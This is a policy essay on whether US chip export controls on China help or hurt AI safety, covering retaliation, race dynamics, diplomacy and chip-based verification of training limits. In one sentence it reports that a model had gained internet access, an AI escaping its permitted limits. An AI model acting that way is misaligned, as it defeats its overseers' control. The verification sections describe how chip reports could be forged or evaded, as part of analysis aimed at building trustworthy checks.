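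In April, Xiao (2026) wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington still talks about AI safety, but that this talk is "increasingly fused with national security considerations", and that security arguments could become "tools of exclusion". This is a fair description of Washington. Safety supporters can say that their reasons differ, but Beijing responds to the policy, which has mostly followed the hawks' reasons or commercial ones.

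The claim about hostile intent therefore seems right, and it can hold even if neither side misunderstands the other. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. Each side can act defensively and still leave the other less secure, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

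### Retaliation and the rare-earth controls

China has answered several American restrictions with restrictions of its own, and after 2022 it did so quickly.

| US step | China's next major trade step | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 | 66 |
| Stricter chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite exports, 20 October 2023 | 3 |
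| Rule on memory and equipment, 2 December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Wide rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | 10 |
| Remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Longer suspension of the gallium ban, 24 November 2026 | 8 |

A new export regime takes more than a day to draft, so Beijing must have prepared some of these measures in advance. They could still be retaliation, since a government can keep a response ready until it has a reason to use it.

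The October 2025 case is the most serious. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. Cui estimated in Geopolitechs that the Affiliates Rule, with its 50% ownership test, had raised the number of Chinese organisations under US controls from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

The Affiliates Rule came in the middle of a rapid exchange of measures between the United States and China. On 12 September, just before trade talks in Madrid, the United States put 23 Chinese companies on its Entity List. The next day, China opened two trade investigations into American chips and chip policy. The United States listed 11 more Chinese organisations on 16 September, right after the talks, and China penalised six American ones on 25 September. The United States issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September and made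 another round of listings on 8 October.

On 9 October, China's commerce ministry published seven announcements. One required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to sell certain products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare-earth technology. It copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule and included a 50% ownership test like the one Washington had just introduced. Another announcement barred 14 American organisations from trading with or investing in China.

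American officials called China's rare-earth rules an escalation that came "out of the blue". Cui calls them reciprocal, and he is right that Washington had plenty of warning, because by his count it had introduced about 20 restrictions since the Madrid talks and Beijing had promised to respond. His claim that China's rules were more restrained is less convincing. They could apply to a foreign product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, whereas the usual American threshold for controlled parts is 25%. The American foreign direct product rule has no such threshold, though, so neither country showed much restraint.

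The episode is imperfect evidence about chip controls. The Affiliates Rule was not specifically about AI chips, and the dispute had begun with tariffs in April. In May 2025, Washington stopped sales of chip design software and some aircraft technology to China because, according to press reports that Cui cites, China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. By then both governments were using export controls against each other in a trade war, and it is impossible to say how much of the October response was about chips.

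China's retaliation also won concessions. Cui thinks Washington first gave ground on its export controls at the London talks in June 2025, after long insisting that they were not negotiable. After the October measures, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year while China suspended its newest rare-earth controls. Beijing now has good reason to think that pressure on minerals can loosen American export rules. This weakens the buying-time argument, because controls that Washington trades away under pressure won't preserve a lead for long.

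### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese companies compete with American ones, but a dangerous race also requires a willingness to accept greater risks in order to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in China. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

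Official Chinese plans mostly support this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, such as more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It did not set a date for building AI that outperforms people at everything.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200s is stronger evidence, because it hurt China's own AI companies. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would almost certainly have taken the chips. Suppose a racing government would refuse them one time in ten, and a government with other priorities would refuse them half the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Beijing was racing should then lower it to about 17%.

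Most of the evidence on the other side comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the eventual aim was superintelligence. Chinese developers have also tried hard to get American chips. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, ABC News reported. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless.

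Critics of the race story should take this evidence about companies seriously, since companies do most of the racing in the United States too. But a Chinese company needs its government to let it have enough chips to build superintelligence, and Beijing has put domestic chipmakers first. The public record suggests that some Chinese developers are moving as fast as they can while the state pursues wide adoption of AI and independence from foreign suppliers. A secret state project is possible, since one training run needs only a small share of Huawei's output, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public.

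So after four years, the controls have pushed Beijing into a race to make chips, but not yet into a race to superintelligence. Xiao says that tighter foreign controls are "accelerating efforts to strengthen domestic innovation ecosystems", which fits the record of China's chip industry.

This is only moderately reassuring, because Chinese leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is near. If they change their minds, they will already have a domestic chip industry to race with and a long history of American attempts to hold them back. The controls could then become most provocative just when their supporters think they are most useful.

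### The race story inside the United States

American politicians and companies often describe AI as a race with China when they argue against regulation. Abiri collects several examples. In a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and warned about authoritarian governments that steal AI. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

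Rendall and colleagues add that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases where groups that had inside information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

The story matters for safety because people use it as a reason not to slow down. For example, ABC News reported that Trump made his remark about winning AI while dismissing calls for a slowdown, the day after Amodei's September essay appeared.

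It is less clear that the chip controls strengthen the story. They would most plausibly do so through politics. To get the controls through Congress and keep them in force, supporters have to keep saying that China is dangerous and close behind, and opponents of safety laws can use the same claims. For example, opponents could quote Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead to argue against the regulation he wants.

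But the story would remain popular without the controls. Nvidia has used it to argue for selling more chips to China, and OpenAI and Google used it to ask for lighter rules at home. If Washington dropped every chip control, the people who persuaded it would probably call that the way to win the race. The story seems to have contributed more to the controls than they have to its spread. Safety supporters can still choose whether to repeat it, and Mowshowitz's objection to adversarial framing applies even for people who agree with him about the chips.

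### Older causes, and the danger of parity

Supporters of the controls point out that the rivalry began before the first chip rule in October 2022. China's government announced in 2017 its goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two countries began a tariff war in 2018, and the US measures against ZTE and Huawei also preceded the chip controls. However, a critic can accept all of this and still argue that the controls made the rivalry worse, and the ZTE and Huawei cases show that earlier export restrictions contributed to it.

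China also has its own reasons to build AI. It wants economic growth with a shrinking workforce, a stronger military, and better tools for policing and surveillance. It would want these even if Nvidia could sell it any chip. These reasons explain why China competes in AI generally, but not why it would risk building superintelligence, which the Communist Party has good reason to fear if nobody can control it. So this is a good reply to the claim that the controls created the competition, but the controls could still make it more reckless.

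The strongest reply is that a close race may be more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because developers who are nearly tied have the most to gain from cutting corners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in June 2024. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

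Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States approached superintelligence, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow its government at a tolerable cost. They note that states have started wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The controls may weaken one restraint on China, because it has less to lose from a war that stops Taiwan's chip factories if it already can't buy their best chips.

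They also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, a strike on data centres might not end an American programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. That looks more likely than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote, because AI now does much of the research at leading American developers.

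A close race makes accidents more likely because both sides hurry, while a side that is falling far behind has more reason to use sabotage or force before it is too late. Chip controls reduce the risk of accidents if the leader uses its extra time well, but they increase the risk of sabotage or force. Accidents seem the bigger problem at present, because the gap is six to nine months and the Chinese government is turning away good chips. That could change if the controls produce the lead of one to two years that Anthropic wants by 2028, particularly if American officials keep saying that the winner will dominate.

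### When Washington loosened and tightened the rules

If the controls drive hostility, relations should tend to improve when Washington loosens them and worsen when it tightens them. The record since 2025 doesn't fit that pattern very well.

Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025. The two sides extended their tariff truce in August, but by September they were blacklisting each other's companies, and in October they had their worst trade crisis of the autumn. Washington allowed sales of the far stronger H200 in January 2026, and Beijing blocked most of them. Trump and Xi's three meetings that year suggest warmer relations, but the thaw had begun in Busan in October 2025, before Trump announced the H200 decision, so that decision can't have started it.

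The November 2026 tightening looked like a deliberate provocation. BIS issued the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Drawing on a Bloomberg report, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described an unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. The rule seemed to break that bargain. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (the state-run Global Times, 2026). *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a response.

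Two days after that threat, the leaders held hands and briefly hugged. Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" and Xi of the need to "manage differences", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing could also have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

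The extension is good evidence that Beijing does not retaliate automatically. It is weaker evidence of goodwill, because the two governments had probably settled the matter in September. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that they agreed that month to extend their trade truce by two months, the same length of time that the minerals suspension now lasts. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America story in Alaska Native News, reported that analysts also linked the two dates. China kept an existing bargain even though it accused the United States of breaking one, but it offered nothing new.

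Comparisons like these are weak evidence. There are few cases, and chips were never the only issue. In September 2026 the two governments were also arguing about tariffs, farm purchases and slow deliveries of rare earths. A president who wants a good summit may approve chip sales to get one, in which case the push for better relations causes the loosening. Likewise, officials may tighten the rules when they expect little retaliation. BIS credited the November rule partly to the Treasury Department, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, also negotiates with Beijing on trade and was well placed to judge what Beijing would tolerate.

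The answer also depends on how soon after a rule one judges its effect. Ten days after the Affiliates Rule, relations were at their worst in months, but after six weeks the two countries had a truce. The November rule is less than three weeks old, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, so Chinese companies have hardly felt it.

Beijing's tone has not softened. On 1 December, the commerce ministry objected to an American warning about the risks of doing business in China and accused Washington of years of "malicious suppression" through export controls and other measures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The same statement asked for a "constructive" relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts still expect the chip rule and the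 unfinished tariff deal to strain the truce. The next clear sign of Beijing's intentions will come around 27 January 2027, when the minerals suspension runs out again, three weeks before the data centres' deadline.

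## Whether the controls block cooperation on shared risks

Critics of the chip controls also say that China won't help the United States manage dangers to both countries while Washington is trying to hold it back. Whether they are right depends on the kind of help. Officials can talk while they distrust each other, and researchers can write papers together while their governments quarrel. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is much harder because it means relying on equipment or records that the other side controls. The controls have done little visible harm to talks so far. They may do more harm to verification, although the two governments have not yet agreed on anything to verify.

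### What the two governments have agreed

Every official US-China meeting on AI has taken place under the chip controls, so there is no record of such meetings from before the controls to compare with. AI only became a summit topic for the two presidents in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, American officials stressed that US policies would not be up for negotiation (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) reports that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but does not mention chips. According to China's State Council's *China, U.S. hold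 first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. Those restrictions plainly include the chip controls, so China did raise them.

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which let the discussion drift into politics and trade. That can't be the whole explanation, because the White House's list of Chinese participants includes the science and industry ministries. The choice of Americans may also have mattered, because it let Chinese officials complain about the chip controls directly to people involved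 in them. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the controls, led the delegation with a State Department official, and the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, also sent people.

RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, discussed how the Chinese complaint could derail later talks. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office, but there is no public evidence that chips were the reason. Beijing has punished Washington by suspending other talks, including climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. It does not appear to have cancelled an AI meeting over chips.

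In November 2024, Biden and Xi each said that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the words MacCarthy and Schonander quote. About two weeks later, the United States restricted exports of memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and China responded by banning gallium exports, but neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

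Government talks on AI restarted in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only an intergovernmental dialogue. Nobody signed anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

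The September summit in Washington went a little further. Both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That week, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because one of them had gained internet access, the sort of incident the channel could handle. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The United States seems to have been the more reluctant partner on that occasion, whereas the charge against the controls rests on the assumption that China is.

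Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS filed its rule on remote access. The Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The most specific result was an agreement on military AI, which Bessent described in two ways in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" may start without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Bessent did not say which one the leaders had agreed on. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's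 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts with a complaint from each side | — |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | — |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No signed agreement | A dialogue on AI (both sides); a protocol on non-state actors (Bessent) |
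| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | — |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI (Chinese account) | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) |

Beijing protested loudly about the chip controls before the Shenzhen meeting, but it does not appear to have made easing them a condition for talking about AI. This counts against the simple version of the charge, that China won't discuss safety while the controls last.

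### Why the talks are a weak test

The governments have agreed only to measures that require them to give up very little. Neither wanted a computer to launch its nuclear weapons, and an incident channel doesn't require either to train smaller models. MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit agreements to such measures for now. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country shares its methods for testing and securing models without making its own precautions depend on the other's. They would keep export controls out of the talks and would not use the talks to hold back Chinese models.

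Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls, says they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He hopes the talks will produce agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn an exchange of good practice into an arms control negotiation.

The controls matter much more in McGuire's version. Chinese and American officials can exchange testing methods without discussing chips. But if Washington asked China to limit its models while also restricting the chips they run on, Chinese officials would almost certainly bring up the chips. Keeping the controls off the agenda would be hard, whether or not Washington should offer to relax them. So far, no one can tell whether the controls would prevent an agreement that required real sacrifices, because neither government has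 seriously proposed one.

Other obstacles to cooperation would remain without the controls. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, left China out. Anthropic gave no Chinese organisation access to Mythos, and Dario Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China also has its own reasons for caution. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been using AI for economic growth, and the government probably supports CnAISDA, the body that represents China in international AI safety work, mainly because it wants to take part in global governance.

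### Research and the argument over the word "safety"

Chinese and American researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, American researchers' foreign co-authors have most often come from China since 2017, when it overtook Britain. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

These figures can't show how the controls affected research, because the safety data end in 2022, the year the controls began. Data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete and are left out. Bucknall and colleagues mention in a footnote that the controls have affected cooperation on AI, but they mean cooperation between governments and do not estimate the effect.

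Export rules can also directly hinder joint research. Universities may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the US list of controlled goods and technologies. The AI developer Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. Eight months later, BIS put it on the Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to discuss safety with Zhipu, but many company lawyers would probably advise against it.

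Unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts have continued quietly despite the tensions, according to *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026). Their subjects include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has taken part in such meetings and wants more of them, which gives her a reason to describe them favourably. She also warns that treating AI purely as a contest makes safety cooperation politically difficult when it is most needed.

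American safety arguments also reach Chinese readers without any meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 Chinese media sources covering four Western works, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In 85% of the sources, the writer took no position on the work. Only 43% mentioned US-China competition, although it is a central theme of all four works. One near-complete translation of Amodei's essay left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

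Amodei's support for chip controls has not stopped Chinese technology readers from taking his warnings seriously, though that may be partly because many of them never see the hostile passages. The study covers online media, so it provides little evidence of how officials react.

The most direct argument over whether the controls damage this kind of exchange is between Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab and the pseudonymous siliconranch. According to siliconranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian argues in her post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that the controls are not a form of AI safety and that Americans who say they are harm the cause in China. She describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their export control work, or simply assumed those people would support it, and asks why anyone would naturally expect a person from China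 to help with such research. She cites a saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

Qian makes a related argument about science in general, warning in the subtitle of *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

siliconranch agrees that Americans should not expect Chinese help with the controls, and calls Qian's advice to researchers "fantastic". The disagreement is about the cause. siliconranch thinks the controls do reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that the embarrassments come from researchers who forget that the policy creates winners and losers. Both accept that the controls hinder engagement at least somewhat. siliconranch ranks the options by analogy with nuclear weapons: limiting their spread while cooperating on safety is best, limiting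 their spread alone is second, and cooperation alone is worst.

The nuclear analogy is weaker than it looks because China has not agreed to the chip controls. Almost every country without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

siliconranch also argues that different people do the two jobs. The US government and RAND work on controls, while the American evaluator METR and Concordia, a Beijing safety organisation, lead engagement. A Chinese researcher can therefore trust METR without trusting the Commerce Department. This is true of some organisations, but the separation is much less clean than siliconranch suggests. Chhabra worked on the controls and then led the delegation in Geneva. Two of the authors of *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*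 work at RAND. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls and also says it supports dialogue with Chinese experts.

Qian therefore seems right about the label, even if siliconranch is right about the policy. Someone in Washington can support the controls on safety grounds without telling a Chinese colleague that they are for everyone's benefit. The label may also make other safety proposals look like a cover for containment, which would most damage proposals to monitor Chinese data centres.

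### How a chip can report on itself

If the two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and the chips could supply some of it. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign a report about what it is doing, and an inspector checks the signature against a matching public key. If nobody can extract the secret key or tamper with the chip, the inspector knows which chip sent the report.

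A chip can show roughly where it is in a similar way. A trusted computer sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

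Checking what a chip is used for is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from permitted runs. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of a country's chips and inspectors examined *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one of those chips would be

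1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 3% of the compute that Huawei is expected to produce this year. If Huawei's output this year were China's entire stock of chips, inspectors who sampled 100 of them would catch the run about 95% of the time. But this assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips. If the developer used unlisted chips, inspectors could examine thousands of listed ones without detecting the run.

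Using a chip's reports to verify an agreement requires trust in the chip's supplier. A manufacturer that keeps copies of the secret keys can forge reports. It can also release new control software for the chip, or hide a function among billions of transistors where the buyer is unlikely to find it. A government that lets inspectors use the reports must believe that the chip reveals only what the agreement allows, and the inspectors must believe that the reports are true. Washington would be fairly comfortable with an American chip in a Chinese data centre but Beijing would not, and a Chinese chip would reverse their positions.

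### The H20 dispute

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how quickly that trust can disappear. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would be allowed to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to monitor or control it. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or a kill switch, and China did not publish evidence of any.

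The regulator may have been looking for an excuse. Chinese officials were already annoyed by American remarks about making China dependent on the H20, and Huawei stood to gain if customers became nervous. But Washington had given the regulator reason for suspicion. Chatham House explains that the Chip Security Act would use location checks to stop the diversion of American chips, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such checks. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China.

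Supporters of location checks usually want only to verify where a chip is, not to shut it down remotely. Beijing has little reason to rely on that difference, because Washington designed the checks to enforce a policy against China and Beijing can't easily confirm that a chip with one agreed function has no others.

The debate tends to overlook that the dispute also affects whether Beijing could check American compliance. Under an agreement that limited both countries, China would have to check American data centres, which run mostly on chips from Nvidia and other American companies. If the Chinese government thinks Washington can order Nvidia to put a back door in the H20, it will also think Washington can order Nvidia to falsify reports about training in those data centres.

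The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for dealing with this kind of distrust. It let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft. The equivalent for AI might be a monitoring device that engineers from both countries design together and either side can take apart. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for measuring nuclear tests, which helped with later arms control.

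### If China uses only its own chips

Jeffrey Ding argues in a ChinAI footnote that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if verification built into chips proves useful. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

The clearest drawback of the controls is that China would be harder to monitor through American hardware if it had only Huawei's chips. Nvidia could build a reporting function into every chip it sold to Alibaba, and its sales records would give inspectors an initial list of those chips. Neither is possible for chips that SMIC makes and Huawei sells. Outsiders already have to estimate Huawei's output from indirect evidence such as the supply of memory.

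Smuggling may be a bigger problem for inspectors than China making its own chips. Inspectors need a complete list of chips, and owners have the most reason to leave smuggled ones off it. If the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 were about as powerful as H100s, they could complete nearly five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days. The controls create this hidden stock, although they also reduce China's total chip supply.

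The controls help verification in other ways. Smuggling has given American companies a reason to develop location checks for chips, and the Chip Security Act would make these checks more common. The equipment controls also limit advanced chipmaking in China to a few factories, so inspectors who had Beijing's permission would have fewer places to count chips.

Ding is right that the controls make verification harder, but selling China more Nvidia chips now would probably not recover much of the lost opportunity. Beijing has been turning away H200s and is unlikely to make American hardware the basis for inspecting its most important data centres. Even before the controls, reports from Nvidia chips would have satisfied only one side, so they were not enough for a treaty that binds both countries. Such a treaty needs a method that does not depend on trusting the other country's supplier, such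 as jointly designed monitors, inspectors on site or measurements of electricity use.

### Whether a lead gives leverage

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper argues instead that the prospects for engaging China on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because the lead would let the United States influence safety in China and give Beijing a reason to cooperate. The paper gives no historical example and does not describe the deal Washington would offer. Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer, and Peter Salib expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second.

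A small extension of the earlier race model shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose Washington offers Beijing a deal that removes the risk of disaster but freezes the American lead. As before, a side values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. The deal is therefore worth 1 − *e* to China. If China refuses, there is a chance *h* that the race ends in disaster. If it doesn't, China wins with probability *p*. Refusing is then worth

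(1 − *h*) × (1 − *e* + *pe*),

so China should accept when

*h* > *pe* ÷ (1 − *e* + *pe*).

| China's chance of winning (*p*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk of disaster above which China accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.5 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 40% | 0.9 | 78% |

If controls cut China's chance of winning from 40% to 10% and change nothing else, China should accept the deal at a much lower risk of disaster. This is the sensible part of Anthropic's claim. But China may also fear a long American lead more than a short one, particularly if American officials talk about dominance. If enmity rises to 0.9 as China's chance of winning falls, the lead makes a deal less likely, because China must see a 47% risk of disaster before it accepts, up from 29% before the controls.

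If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they will refuse a freeze however far behind they are. Persuading them that the danger is real could do more for a deal than extending the US lead by another six months. That is a good reason to protect the research contacts that Qian worries about.

There is some historical support for each side. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of what Britain and the United States were each allowed, partly because it could not afford to race against American shipyards. But it grew to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China refused to join the partial nuclear test ban in 1963, when it was far behind, and tested its first bomb a year later. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, when it already had an arsenal the treaty let it keep. The United States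 and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

A lead makes it easier to share safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. The designs were simple and revealed little about the weapons, and both countries had an interest in preventing an accident. But the Soviets did not have to limit their arsenal in return, so this is evidence that a leader can share safety technology without demanding concessions, but not that it can dictate terms.

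The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* suggested that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be a model for AI in two or three years. In an AI agreement, China would presumably want the status it has in that treaty, as a recognised nuclear power, rather than that of the countries that gave up the technology.

The events of 2026 fit both views. Mythos showed that an American company was ahead in a dangerous capability, and government talks restarted soon afterwards. Anthropic could cite this as evidence of leverage. But Mythos also gave both governments a new reason to fear attacks by criminals, and their first topic was keeping such models away from non-state actors. The American lead hardly changed over the year, so it can't explain much of the change in diplomacy.

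A Chinese offer to accept burdensome limits, such as inspections or a cap on training runs, after the American lead had clearly grown would be better evidence for Anthropic. It would support Salib's view if Beijing rejected a specific offer because it would lock in the American lead, then accepted similar limits once the gap had narrowed. Washington would have to make such an offer first. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but trade is the more urgent business there because the tariff truce runs out on 10 January.

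## Other ways to design the controls

The United States could use its hold over the chip supply differently. Six alternatives have supporters, most of whom say their design would keep much of the controls' safety benefit while provoking China less. The table roughly rates each one against the rules in force in early December 2026.

| Design | Slowing dangerous AI | Indigenization | Hostility | Cooperation |
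| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent compute to Chinese firms but sell no chips | Slows China less, though operators can cut off a customer | Slower | Slightly lower | The US can watch Chinese training, but not the reverse |
| Sell older chips | Slows China much less | Little change while Beijing protects Huawei | Lower, unless officials boast of dependence | Little effect |
| Restrict equipment more than chips | Slows China less now, perhaps more later | Slower | About the same | Fewer Chinese factories to inspect |
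| Coalition of approved countries | Slows outsiders more | Faster | Higher | Better among members, worse with China |
| Bind US developers too | Slows the US | No effect | Slightly lower | Gives Beijing a limit to match |
| Trade chips for verified limits on training | Slows both countries, if the checks work | Slower, if Beijing accepts the chips | Lower | Much better |

### Renting compute instead of selling chips

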